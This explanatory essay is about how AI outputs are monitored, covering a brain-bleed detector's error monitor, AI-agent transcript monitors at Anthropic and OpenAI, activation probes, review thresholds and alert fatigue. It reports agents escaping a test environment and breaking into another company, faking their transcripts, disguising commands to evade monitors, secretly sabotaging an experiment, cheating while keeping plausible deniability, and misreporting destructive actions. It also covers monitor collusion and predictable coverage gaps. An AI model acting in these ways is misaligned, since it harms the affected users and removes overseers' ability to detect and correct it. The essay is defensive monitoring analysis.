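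Fang and colleagues estimated how the monitor would perform elsewhere by resampling the scans so that 30%, 15% or 5% showed bleeding. They assumed that radiologists would correct every error the monitor flagged. The gains below are relative to the detector's accuracy on reports of the same kind.

| Scans with bleeding | Gain, bleeding reported | False alarms, bleeding reported | Gain, no bleeding reported | False alarms, no bleeding reported |
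|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

Alerts on positive reports were worthwhile at every prevalence. Alerts on negative reports clearly helped at 30% prevalence, but produced about as many false alarms as gains at 15% and more false alarms than gains at 5%, because fewer negative reports are wrong when bleeding is rare. At Fang and colleagues' institution, 35% of in-patient scans showed bleeding but only 6.5% of emergency scans did, so the same thresholds could suit one department and not another.

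The percentages are hard to compare directly because the false alarm figures match the study's counts only if they are shares of all scans. In 1,000 scans at 5% prevalence, alerts on positive reports would correct about 11 errors and prompt one or two needless checks, while alerts on negative reports would find about 4 missed bleeds and prompt 14 needless checks. A hospital that considers a missed bleed much worse than a needless check could reasonably keep the alerts on negative reports. The more serious weakness is that the alerts would leave unflagged 16 of the roughly 20 bleeds the detector would miss.

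The monitor generally got better at finding errors as Fang and colleagues increased the number of extra models from one to four or five. More training data usually helped too, but when only 5% of scans showed bleeding, small networks trained on just 5% of the data did best. This is probably because large networks trained on all the data had adapted too closely to a collection in which 41% of scans showed bleeding.

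### Turning agreement into advice

A radiologist needs advice rather than a raw agreement score, so Fang and colleagues divided the scores into three levels, with different thresholds for positive and negative reports. They chose the thresholds with expert radiologists after checking the detector's accuracy at each level of agreement.

| Extra models that agree with the detector | Detector reports bleeding | Detector reports no bleeding |
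|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | Increased confidence | Increased confidence |
| 3 or 4 of 5 | Similar confidence | Similar confidence |
| 1 or 2 of 5 | Decreased confidence | Similar confidence |
| 0 of 5 | Decreased confidence | Decreased confidence |

Suppose the detector reports no bleeding, but four of the five extra models report bleeding. One model agrees with the detector, so agreement is 20% and the radiologist sees "similar confidence". If all five reported bleeding, agreement would be zero and the radiologist would see "decreased confidence". When the detector reports bleeding, 20% agreement is already low enough for "decreased confidence".

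The stricter limit for negative reports keeps false alarms down. When Fang and colleagues lowered confidence for negative reports with up to two models in agreement, needless reviews rose and the relative gain in accuracy fell. But under the stricter limit, a four-to-one vote against the detector produces no warning. A hospital could show the vote next to the confidence level so that a radiologist can tell this case from one where four models agree with the detector.

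For decreased confidence, the original study suggests setting the detector's answer aside and reading the scan in the usual way. A later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), matches the three levels to proceeding with certainty, taking a closer look and seeking a second opinion. A second opinion requires another doctor, so each false alarm takes up more staff time than it would under the original advice.

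### Errors that the monitor and the reviewer share

"Proceeding with certainty" is risky advice when the detector reports no bleed. On 138 scans, the detector and all five extra models gave the same wrong answer. Of these, 117 were missed bleeds, or 22% of all the bleeds the detector missed. The study's accuracy gains imply that only about 19% of missed bleeds led to a "decreased confidence" alert, so a missed bleed was at least as likely to come with extra reassurance as with a warning.

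These were mostly scans with extremely subtle bleeding or features that closely resemble it, such as calcium deposits or tumours. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues note that such scans are also difficult for radiologists. This undermines the usual argument for adding human review, that a person will catch what the software misses.

How much the monitor helps depends on how often it fails on the same scans as the radiologist. Suppose a radiologist working alone would miss 5 bleeds in 100, and the monitor gives false reassurance on 22 in 100. If these failures were unrelated, both would occur on about one bleed in 100. If the radiologist's five misses were all among the monitor's 22, both would occur on five, and the monitor would prevent none of the radiologist's errors. The study can't show where real radiologists fall between these extremes, because it assumed that they correct every flagged scan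 and did not test them on unflagged scans.

Reassurance from agreement between models could make a radiologist less accurate. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues report that physicians are more likely to rely on an AI system's output when it comes with clear information about confidence. A radiologist who sees that six models agree could stop looking too soon to spot a faint bleed. A hospital can reduce this risk by showing only the warnings on negative reports, or by having radiologists record their own reading before they see the level of agreement.

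Adding similar models or another reader of the same image may not help much, because the same scans may be difficult for them too. A reviewer gains more from evidence the models did not have, such as the patient's symptoms, an earlier scan or a repeat scan hours later. Fang and colleagues suggest training the monitor's extra models on artificially generated difficult cases, including faint bleeds and features that mimic bleeding. The policy brief reports that the monitor's performance differed by gender, age and race, so it may be weaker for some patients.

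## Signals from language models and AI agents

The signals described so far work best when a model picks one answer from a short list, such as "bleeding" or "no bleeding". A coding agent may spend hours editing files and running commands. It can go wrong in ways that nobody listed in advance, so someone has to read what it did.

Agent transcripts can take a lot of reading. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a hacking benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), according to Hall and Thompson's *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026). METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident and spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to help with the analysis. A company whose staff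 use agents every day can't have people read every transcript, so AI models read them first and people see a small selection.

### How a transcript monitor works

A transcript monitor is usually a language model with written instructions. A typical pipeline has five steps:

1. Software records the transcript as a series of exchanges. Each exchange has a prompt, which contains the instructions and the work so far, and a completion, which is what the agent writes next, including its reasoning and commands.
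2. The monitor reads an exchange and checks it against a written list of concerns.
3. If a concern applies, the monitor assigns a severity level.
4. A filter removes common false alarms and summarises what remains.
5. People read the most serious cases and decide what to do.

The list of concerns determines what the monitor looks for. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report that Anthropic published in August, reproduces the company's list:

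- severe violations of the user's intent, or deception of the user
- weakening Anthropic's security, or AI safety more broadly
- deliberate sabotage of the assigned task
- attempts to make agents harder to observe, including by manipulating monitors
- anything that contributes to eight routes to serious harm, such as an agent copying itself out of the company's control

These descriptions are much broader than the short programs Kang and colleagues wrote to check for specific mistakes. A language model can apply the label "deliberate sabotage" to a kind of sabotage nobody had thought of, but its judgement is less predictable than a program's. Mowshowitz would add to the list anything the monitor can't explain. That would probably produce many more alerts, but it could reveal problems that fit none of the other descriptions.

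Designers also have to decide how much text the monitor reads at once. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was using widely inside the company, Anthropic tested a monitor on 20 difficult cases. The monitor flagged 87% of them. With 200,000 tokens of harmless text before each case, it flagged 63%, and with another 200,000 tokens after each case, it flagged 32%. A monitor that reads only the finished transcript could therefore miss an action it would have caught when it happened. Anthropic runs its monitor many times during a transcript, so a suspicious action is likely to be near the end of the text on at least one reading.

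The monitor in that test reasoned in writing before giving its verdict. An earlier version gave its verdict immediately and flagged only 5% of the cases with harmless text on both sides. Reasoning takes more computation, and the version that reasoned also flagged 1% of ordinary internal traffic, up from 0.3% for the earlier version. Some of the extra flags may identify real problems, but all of them add work for the filter.

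### Conflicts between actions and instructions

The most useful signal in a transcript is a conflict between what the agent did and what someone told it to do. Detecting a conflict, unlike detecting an anomaly, doesn't require a record of how agents normally behave. An anomaly detector could also flag a very unusual action that the user asked for, or miss a routine one that the user had forbidden.

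Suppose an engineer asks an agent to cancel the 12 test jobs it started that morning on a shared computing cluster, and to leave everyone else's jobs alone. The agent lists the jobs under the team's account and finds 212. It writes in its reasoning that these must all be its own, runs a command that cancels every job under the account, and tells the engineer that it has cancelled its test jobs. A monitor can make three comparisons:

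| Comparison | Evidence in the transcript | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Action with instruction | The engineer allowed 12 cancellations, and the agent made 212 | Yes |
| Action with reasoning | The agent believed all the jobs were its own, and acted on that belief | No |
| Report with action | The agent reported cancelling its own jobs, but 200 belonged to other people | Yes, probably by mistake |

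The monitor then needs a severity level. A company could use a simple scale like this one:

| Level | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No conflict | None |
| 1 | The agent exceeded its instructions but did no real harm | Store the case and look for patterns |
| 2 | The agent did real harm or got around a restriction, with no sign of deception | A person reviews it the same day |
| 3 | The agent hid what it did, sabotaged the task or interfered with monitoring | The system contacts a reviewer immediately |

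The case of the cancelled jobs would be level 2. With the same commands and final report, it would be level 3 if the agent had written that most of the jobs belonged to other people and that it would be better not to mention this.

Scoring harm and intent on a single scale can also cause reviewers to miss serious accidents. Anthropic reports two incidents in which Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of cluster jobs. The monitor flagged the exchanges, but the later filter did not pass them on to people, probably because it emphasised the routes to catastrophic harm. Anthropic wrote that it would have wanted to see them. One remedy is to score harm and intent separately and send a case to a reviewer if either score is high.

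Intent is the harder of the two to score. In one case at OpenAI, an automated process asked a model for the time hundreds of times. The model started writing replies that looked like commands from a user, including one to delete the folder that holds login keys. OpenAI judged this closer to extreme confusion than a serious attempt at manipulation. But the model may also have been trying to make the questions stop, and a reviewer who read the transcript that way might choose a higher level.

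Some conflicts don't appear in the agent's final report. In a study of covert sabotage, Anthropic found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an AI research experiment and secretly set numbers the experiment depended on to zero. It let the run appear successful and disclosed the change only when directly asked. To catch this, a monitor would have to compare the code the agent changed with the experiment it was asked to run.

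Instructions can also cause the problem. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the same report that Mowshowitz discusses, describes an agent whose outdated instructions led it to start other agents with their permission checks switched off. One of these deleted many jobs on a sensitive cluster. Comparing the first agent's actions with its instructions would have revealed no conflict, so a list of concerns also needs items such as weakened security. No monitor covered any of the agents, and Anthropic learned about them from the missing jobs.

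### Whether the monitor should see the agent's reasoning

The cancelled jobs show that an agent's written reasoning can reveal whether an act was a mistake or deliberate. It can also reveal a plan before the agent carries it out. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident, which concluded that the company's current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The system was not running on those agents. OpenAI made this estimate about its own product after the fact, but a day would have given people enough time to intervene.

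Anthropic's tests on SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which an agent attempts a hidden harmful task alongside an ordinary one, give a rough idea of how much seeing an agent's reasoning helps a monitor. The monitor flagged 94% of attempts by agents that did not write out extended reasoning and 97% of attempts by agents that did. The earlier monitor, which gave its verdicts immediately, flagged 89% and 94%, respectively. These differences are small and don't isolate the effect of seeing the reasoning, because an agent that reasons first may also act differently.

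A monitor can detect a problem from an agent's reasoning even when the agent doesn't state it openly. Another Anthropic monitor, given only the agents' reasoning, flagged 96% of a set of SHADE-Arena attempts selected for stealthiness. It flagged 97% in a version of the test without direct discussion of the hidden goal. It flagged only 72% of single pieces of reasoning that researchers had another model write in the role of a misaligned agent. In some of the cases it missed, the agent considered a harmful action and then rejected it.

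The main argument against relying on an agent's reasoning is that the agent writes it. An agent may leave out its real reasons or try to change the record. Henry cites METR's finding that the agents in the Hugging Face incident researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some successful faking. The faking was small in scale, but METR could not rule out better attempts that it had missed.

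A company can reduce this risk by storing transcripts where agents can't change them and comparing them with records from other systems. In the cluster example, the cluster's log would show 212 cancellations whatever the agent wrote. The company could also run one monitor that receives the agent's reasoning and another that receives only the actions and instructions. If the first rates a case harmless and the second rates it serious, a person can check whether the agent had a good explanation or wrote a persuasive excuse.

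Training a model on the monitor's verdicts can teach it to leave its plans out of its written reasoning, which limits how a company can use those verdicts for retraining.

### Probes and tools that translate activations

A company with access to a model's internals doesn't have to rely on what the model writes. It can train an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations while it works. The simplest kind computes

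score = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations at one layer for one token, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. To train the probe, researchers collect examples with and without the behaviour they want to detect, record the activations, and choose w and b so that the scores separate the two groups. In use, the monitor can average the scores over a whole action or take the highest one.

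A probe like this takes almost no extra compute because the model has already computed h. It can score every token as the agent writes, while a transcript reader has to run a second large model over the text. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, applies the method to reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The researchers found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and built probes that detect it in real time.

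A probe has two weaknesses as a source of alerts. It detects only what its training examples represent, so a probe for reward hacking may not react to an agent that leaks a password. It also gives the reviewer a score without an explanation. If the training examples did not separate cheating from writing about cheating, a high score could mean that the agent is doing either one.

Other tools are designed to describe activations in words. According to NeuronFeed, a news site, Anthropic trained Claude to translate its activations into readable text with a method called natural language autoencoders. An autoencoder converts data into another form, in this case text, and then tries to rebuild the original from it. If the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, the text must carry information about them, but some of its statements may still be false. Anthropic has also trained language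 models to answer questions about their own activations, a method it calls activation oracles.

In early testing of Mythos Preview, translating the model's activity gave evidence of cheating that a reviewer would have had little reason to suspect from the submitted answer alone. According to the summary *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an early version of the model accidentally saw answers it was not supposed to have. It submitted the leaked value but widened the stated margin of error to avoid looking suspicious. The translation tool described the model's activity as "generating a strategic response to cheat while maintaining plausible deniability." Anthropic did not observe this behaviour in the final version.

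| | Transcript reader | Activation probe | Translation tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reads | Instructions, text and actions | Activations | Activations |
| What it produces | A verdict with written reasons | A score | A description in words |
| Main advantage | Can compare actions with instructions | Cheap enough to run all the time | Can suggest what the agent left unwritten |
| Main weakness | Depends on an honest, complete record | Detects only what it was trained on | The description may be wrong |

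Henry argues that investigators of the Hugging Face incident should have been able to examine the model's internals, but quotes a December 2025 assessment by Google DeepMind's interpretability team that most existing techniques work poorly on large models and long agent tasks. Until these tools improve, it makes sense to use probes and translation to choose transcripts for closer reading, but not to treat a low score as proof that an agent behaved well.

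### OpenAI's pipeline

In March 2026, OpenAI described using GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model, to monitor 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The monitor read everything the coding agent saw and did, including its reasoning, and sent more serious cases to people within 30 minutes. Most of the remaining 0.1% came from custom or local set-ups.

According to IT Brief UK, the system had been running for five months and had monitored tens of millions of coding sessions. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserved for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming. The moderate alerts averaged about seven a day, few enough for people to read each one carefully.

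The agents' misbehaviour included disguising commands to get past monitors, calling other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI found no sign of motives beyond completing the task. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, and others they had not. This is encouraging but a weak test, because employees tend to report what they can easily see. The absence of alerts at the highest level could mean that no agent was scheming, or that the monitor failed to recognise one that was.

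By October, OpenAI had added more layers. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as layer 0, followed by a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. This order saves compute, because a probe uses little enough to run widely, while an investigating agent may need many steps for a single case. The added investigation could also give reviewers more information than a flag and a severity level. But if later layers receive only what earlier ones pass on, a case that the probes miss may never reach them.

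### Anthropic's pipeline

Anthropic checks all of some kinds of traffic and a sample of the rest, using two monitors built from its Claude models. One receives only the completion, so it is cheaper to run but usually can't compare an action with the user's instructions. The other also receives the prompt. The rates below come from the August 2026 report, as Mowshowitz and the security blogger give them.

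| Traffic | What the monitor reads | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Completions with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | Completion only | All |
| Other completions with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Completion only | 5% |
| Actions with potential impact, from the most common coding agent software | Prompt and completion | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and completion | 0.2% |
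| All traffic | Prompt and completion | 0.02%, not consistently |
| Anything the completion-only monitor flags | Prompt and completion | All |

The 25% rate covers a larger share of agents than of actions, because most agents take many actions. If the software samples each action independently, the chance of reading at least one of an agent's n actions is 1 − 0.75ⁿ, or 94% for ten actions. At a 0.2% rate, the chance is 2% for ten actions, and it takes about 350 actions to reach 50%. A later action's prompt normally includes the earlier actions, so reading one action can reveal much of what came before it.

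Predictable gaps in monitoring are more dangerous than random ones because an agent could learn to exploit them. Anthropic acknowledges that an AI system aware enough of its situation could in principle predict some of what the monitoring misses. Mowshowitz objects in particular to leaving out steps in which the agent uses no tools, because it could plan or try to persuade a user during those steps. He recommends giving every output at least a small random chance of review. This would take few resources, and a misbehaving agent could not count on any kind of activity going unreviewed.

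A filter then reduces the flags to about 50 cases a week for researchers to read. In April, the filter for the monitor that sees prompts removed 95% of the flags it received. In a small test, the researchers hid five transcripts of simulated attacks in a day's traffic, and the pipeline alerted people to four of them. According to Mowshowitz, by August the filter was cutting false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the true ones. Mowshowitz considers this acceptable if the losses are random, since a model that misbehaves often will still get caught, but a problem if they follow a pattern.

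Staff discuss serious cases and decide how much effort to spend on them. They may reverse the agent's actions, search for similar ones, change the security controls or update the training process. Anthropic presents this as protection against harm it can recover from. It also argues that a model willing to attack would probably do so more than once, giving the monitor several chances to catch it. The supporting calculation assumes that the model attacks independently with the same probability at each of n opportunities. When n is large, the chance of exactly one attack is at most about 37%, whatever that probability is.

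This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the other 63% includes the cases in which the model never attacks. At the same rate, the chance of no attack is also about 37% and the chance of two or more is 26%, so 58% of the models that attack at all would attack only once. The argument works for a model that misbehaves often, but the monitor may have only one chance to catch a model that rarely attacks.

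Anthropic used a similar design for a one-off search after discovering that some of its test agents had reached the real internet. Software first scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that the scan flagged. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about. A simple text search was suitable here because internet access, unlike much deception, leaves recognisable traces.

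Anthropic has since extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its most advanced models, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The two companies' designs still suit different harms. Getting a case to a reviewer within 30 minutes can limit damage that is still spreading, while selecting 50 cases a week is better for finding recurring behavior that the next round of training should correct.

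### Learning from how users respond

A list of concerns is of little help when nobody knows what to look for. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes an OpenAI method that starts with the user's reactions instead:

1. A reasoning model searches past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allow this, for signs that the user's mood got worse.
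2. It considers whether something ChatGPT did could have caused the change, and quotes the evidence.
3. It rates each problem from 0 (no misalignment) to 7 (most severe).
4. Models group similar problems and summarise the patterns for people.

In one conversation, a user asked ChatGPT for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, and ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows without asking for confirmation or making a backup. The user ran it, lost the data and complained. A monitor reading only the request and the code could easily have missed the mistake, because only the user's reaction made it clear. In another conversation, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row with the same offer of further help, though no single reply would have justified an alert.

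A user's worsening mood is a weak signal by itself. Conversations in which it occurred were roughly twice as likely as others to violate OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's written description of how its models should behave. If 2% of other conversations contained a violation, about 4% of these would, so flagging them all would produce about 96 false alarms in every 100 flags. Users also get upset about things the model didn't cause. The method therefore uses mood only to choose which conversations to review, and relies on the reasoning model to judge what happened.

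The signal suits retraining better than immediate review, because the data is already gone by the time the user complains, but developers can see a pattern across many conversations. Using only the text, the method reproduced known differences between OpenAI's models, such as that GPT-5 is less colloquial than GPT-4o and makes fewer untrue statements.

Its main weakness is that it misses harm that users don't mind. Someone who receives flattering but bad advice may leave the conversation happier. The reasoning models found some problems that users apparently had not noticed, but only in conversations where something else had lowered the user's mood. A company can catch some of the missed harm by running the same analysis on a random sample of conversations.

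### When a model monitors its own kind

OpenAI used its latest model to monitor agents built on its latest models, and Anthropic's monitors are Claude models that read the work of other Claude models. Such a monitor may make the same honest mistake as the agent about what is acceptable. It may also recognise misbehaviour and deliberately not report it. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) therefore treats a monitor's ability to detect misbehaviour and its trustworthiness as separate claims that outside evaluators should test.

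The evidence against deliberate collusion is limited but mildly reassuring. Anthropic tested whether a model acting as a monitor would overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself, and saw nothing concerning. The company notes that these tests were small, probably unrealistic and largely graded by another Claude model. In other important settings, such as training, its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts and found few important problems that the models had missed. They chose a substantial minority of these transcripts at random, by text search or by other methods that did not depend on a model's score.

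OpenAI's reply to the objection is to check every session several times with different monitors, including older models. The extra checks help less when the monitors miss the same cases, and the brain-bleed study showed that even models designed to differ can share many misses.

Two models from one company are also likely to have overlapping faults, since they may share training data and methods. A smaller model trained on a larger one's outputs may also inherit its faults. A monitor from another developer would probably be more independent, but using it could mean sending confidential code outside the company.

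Older models also tend to be less capable. Sheahan found that GPT-5 detected problems and judged their severity better than o3, which did better than the still older o1. Replacing the strongest monitor with an older, more independent one could therefore cause more missed cases than it prevents. A better arrangement is to run the strongest model on everything, add a different model where the budget allows, and send people the serious cases on which the models disagree.

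Monitors built on different language models may still share a weakness, because they all read text that the agent wrote. An agent could include a passage meant to mislead any model that reads it. System logs, fixed rules and activation probes don't depend on that text in the same way, so they add a kind of independence that another model reading the transcript can't.

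## Setting thresholds to fit the reviewers' time

A company whose agents produce a million transcripts a week may have enough staff to read only a few dozen of them. Its monitor needs a threshold that produces about that many alerts and includes as many real problems as possible. This is hard when problems are rare, because even a tiny false positive rate across a million transcripts can produce more false alerts than there are bad transcripts.

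### Why most alerts about rare failures are false

Precision depends on the base rate b, the recall r and the false positive rate f. Out of N cases, bN are bad, and the monitor flags rbN of them. The other (1 − b)N are good, and the monitor flags f(1 − b)N of those. When the true alerts are divided by all the alerts, N cancels out:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Suppose 20 of the million transcripts are bad, and the monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 18 bad transcripts and about 1,000 good ones, so its precision is 18/1,018, or 1.8%. Reviewers would open about 57 alerts for each bad transcript they found.

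*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) cites a review rate of 12 alerts an hour for security analysts. At that rate, 1,018 alerts a week would take about 85 hours to review. An agent's transcript usually takes longer to judge than a network alert. At half an hour each, the same number of alerts would occupy about 13 full-time reviewers.

### Adding a second stage

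A second stage checks only the alerts the first stage raised, so it can be slower and more careful. Suppose it keeps 80% of the true alerts and 2% of the false ones. Reviewers then receive about 34 alerts, of which 14 are real, and can read them in 17 hours. Precision rises to 42%, but overall recall falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. In the table, only one number changes at a time.

| Change | Real alerts | False alerts | Precision | Overall recall |
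|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 20 | 42% | 72% |
| First stage flags 1% of good transcripts | 14.4 | 200 | 7% | 72% |
| First stage flags 0.01% of good transcripts | 14.4 | 2 | 88% | 72% |
| First stage catches every bad transcript | 16 | 20 | 44% | 80% |
| Second stage keeps every true alert | 18 | 20 | 47% | 90% |
| Second stage keeps 4% of false alerts | 14.4 | 40 | 26% | 72% |
| 10 bad transcripts a week | 7.2 | 20 | 26% | 72% |

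The false positive rate affects the reviewers' workload most, because it can vary by factors of ten while recall can't exceed 100%. Recall matters more for how many problems go unseen. The last row shows that precision can fall without any fault in the monitor, as it did for the brain-bleed monitor's alerts on negative reports, where bleeding was rare.

Small false positive rates are also hard to measure. If a test on 1,000 good transcripts produces no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. In this example, that would mean 3,000 false alerts a week from the first stage.

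*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 87 core studies of software that filters, ranks or groups security alerts. One filter cut false positives by 53% in an organisation's logs. Another caught 99.6% of the most critical class of alerts, with a false positive rate of 0.001%. Both results come from a team that includes one of the survey's authors, and the second comes from a study of a single organisation. Only a small share of the 87 studies included tests in real operations.

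### When both stages make the same mistakes

The example assumes that the second stage keeps 2% of the good transcripts that the first stage flagged. A developer who measures that rate on ordinary transcripts will probably get too low a figure, because the good transcripts that the first stage flags are the ones that look bad. For example, if a user asks an agent to delete a test database, both stages could flag the deletion as sabotage. If the second stage kept half of the false alerts instead of 2%, reviewers would receive 514 alerts a week, and only 3% would be real.

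Recall, by contrast, is higher when the two stages miss the same transcripts. On its own, the first stage would miss 2 of the 20 bad transcripts and the second would miss 4. If the second stage's four misses include the first stage's two, 16 bad transcripts reach a reviewer, compared with 14 if the misses don't overlap. Two similar stages therefore miss fewer bad transcripts in total, but they also remove fewer false alerts.

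A second stage is most useful when it has information the first lacked, such as the user's instructions or the system's logs. Anthropic's pipeline, for example, rechecks flagged completions, this time with their prompts.

### Working back from a review budget

Instead of choosing a threshold and then looking for people to read the alerts, a company can start with the time its reviewers have:

1. Measure how long a review takes, including recording the decision.
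2. Divide the reviewers' weekly hours by that time, and keep some capacity free for emergencies.
3. Score several past weeks of activity, and set the threshold so that an average week produces that number of alerts.
4. Measure recall at that threshold on known bad cases. If it is too low, improve the monitor or add reviewers.

Two reviewers with 15 hours each can read 60 transcripts a week at half an hour per transcript. If they keep a quarter of that time free, they can review 45 alerts, close to the 50 or so cases a week that Anthropic's researchers read. With 14 real alerts among the 45, about 31 can be false, so the whole pipeline can wrongly flag only about one good transcript in 32,000.

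The free capacity matters because alerts don't arrive evenly. If a pipeline averages 34 independent alerts a week, chance alone will push the number above 45 in roughly one week in 30. Real alert counts vary more, because one fault often sets off many alerts.

Limited review time also affects how a monitor should be evaluated. Ndichu and colleagues recommend measuring how well a system ranks the alerts that analysts have time to read in a day. Most of the ranking studies they review instead report general measures of accuracy, which can be high even when the top of the list is poorly ranked.

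### What too many alerts do to people

Alert fatigue usually means that people respond more slowly, or stop responding, after many alerts that needed no action. The term has no agreed definition (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025, *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*), so studies of it measure different things. The best evidence comes from hospitals and security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks.

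Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115 million network alerts that a US supercomputing centre recorded between 2018 and 2022. The centre received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% of them were associated with successful attacks. Reviewing 24,000 alerts at 12 an hour would take 2,000 hours, and the security team had nine members. From 2020, software handled some of the alerts automatically. The network monitoring still could not detect 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the study period.

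About half of the alerts (49%) were what security analysts call benign triggers: the rule correctly detected an event, but the event had a legitimate explanation. At least another 27% concerned attacks that failed. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed 21 security practitioners, who also attributed most "false positives" to benign triggers. A more accurate detector wouldn't remove benign triggers, because the detector was already right about the event. Removing them requires information about the context, such as whether an employee was deliberately testing the monitor.

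These studies show how many alerts analysts face, but not how much that number affects their performance. *Cry Wolf* (2020) cites research in which rare real events and frequent false alarms reduced operators' performance, but notes that few quantitative experiments have tested security analysts.

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 intensive-care patients over 31 days. They counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Specialist nurses checked 12,671 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false.

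Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 36 nurses in a children's hospital for 210 hours. For each patient, they counted the monitor alarms in the previous two hours that had needed no action. They then modelled how long nurses took to respond to the next potentially critical alarm when no clinician was in the room.

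| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

On the general ward, the slowdown was mainly in the longest delays. The median response was slightly faster in the busiest group than in the quietest, but a quarter of the busiest group's responses took more than 57 minutes, compared with 18 minutes in the quietest group. An average could hide the delays that matter most. The study was too small to adjust for workload, so nurses may have been slower because patients with many alarms also needed more care.

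Slower responses can also reflect good judgement. Bonafide's later study covered 100 patients and more than 11,000 alarms, of which about 0.5% needed action. Nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes and to other alarms in 10.4 minutes, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. The delays endangered no patients, and Bonafide told HealthDay that the nurses' intuition about which alarms mattered was correct. But response times rose by 15% with each hour of a shift, which suggests tiredness played a part.

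Reviewers of agent transcripts make fewer and slower decisions than nurses do, so these figures don't predict their performance. The reviewers may also have less reason to trust their intuition. A nurse knows the patient and can recognise a dangerous rhythm, but when an agent hides what it is doing, the alert it triggers may look like a routine false alarm.

### Severity queues

A severity queue gives each level of alert its own deadline, which protects urgent alerts when the total rises. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) studied 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms in a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones in 132 seconds. The study estimates that 100 extra alarms an hour would add less than a second to the high-severity time and about 21 seconds to the low-severity time. It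 couldn't tell which alarms were true, so it doesn't show whether the slower responses did harm.

A queue is failing if the oldest low-severity alert gets older every week, or if the highest severity level keeps filling up because people label alerts urgent to get them read. Severity describes how bad a problem would be, not how likely it is to be real, so a queue sorted by severity alone can put hundreds of false alerts about disasters ahead of a well-supported alert about moderate damage.

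### Merging duplicates

One fault can produce hundreds of alerts. Yang and colleagues describe an attack in which an intruder took over a server in November 2021 and used it to probe other computers. The server set off 1,100 alerts, 1,069 of them for the same kind of login attempt. Grouping the alerts by server would have given an analyst one case to open.

Alerts from coding agents can usefully be grouped by task, user or faulty instruction. Software can also group alerts by similarity. DeepCASE, which Ndichu and colleagues discuss, clusters similar sequences of events so that an analyst can label a whole cluster at once. It reduced analysts' workload by about 90% in its evaluation.

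Grouping alerts can hide a new problem if the software adds it to a group that a reviewer has already dismissed. This may be happening if a group keeps growing after a reviewer closes it, or if spot checks find unrelated events in the same group. The software should reopen a group when a more severe alert or a new kind of alert joins it.

### Adding up risk before alerting

Some problems appear only when several weak signals are combined. An agent might read a password file, switch off a log and contact an unfamiliar website, and each action might be innocent by itself. In what security teams call risk-based alerting, a monitor can give each action a risk score and alert a person when an agent's total over a period crosses a threshold. If each of these actions scores 0.4 and the threshold is 1, the third one triggers an alert.

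Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested the idea on eight sets of alerts containing simulated attacks. Seven came from test networks and one from a company's live servers. They ranked individual alerts by a weighted combination of five features:

- the severity of the rule that produced the alert
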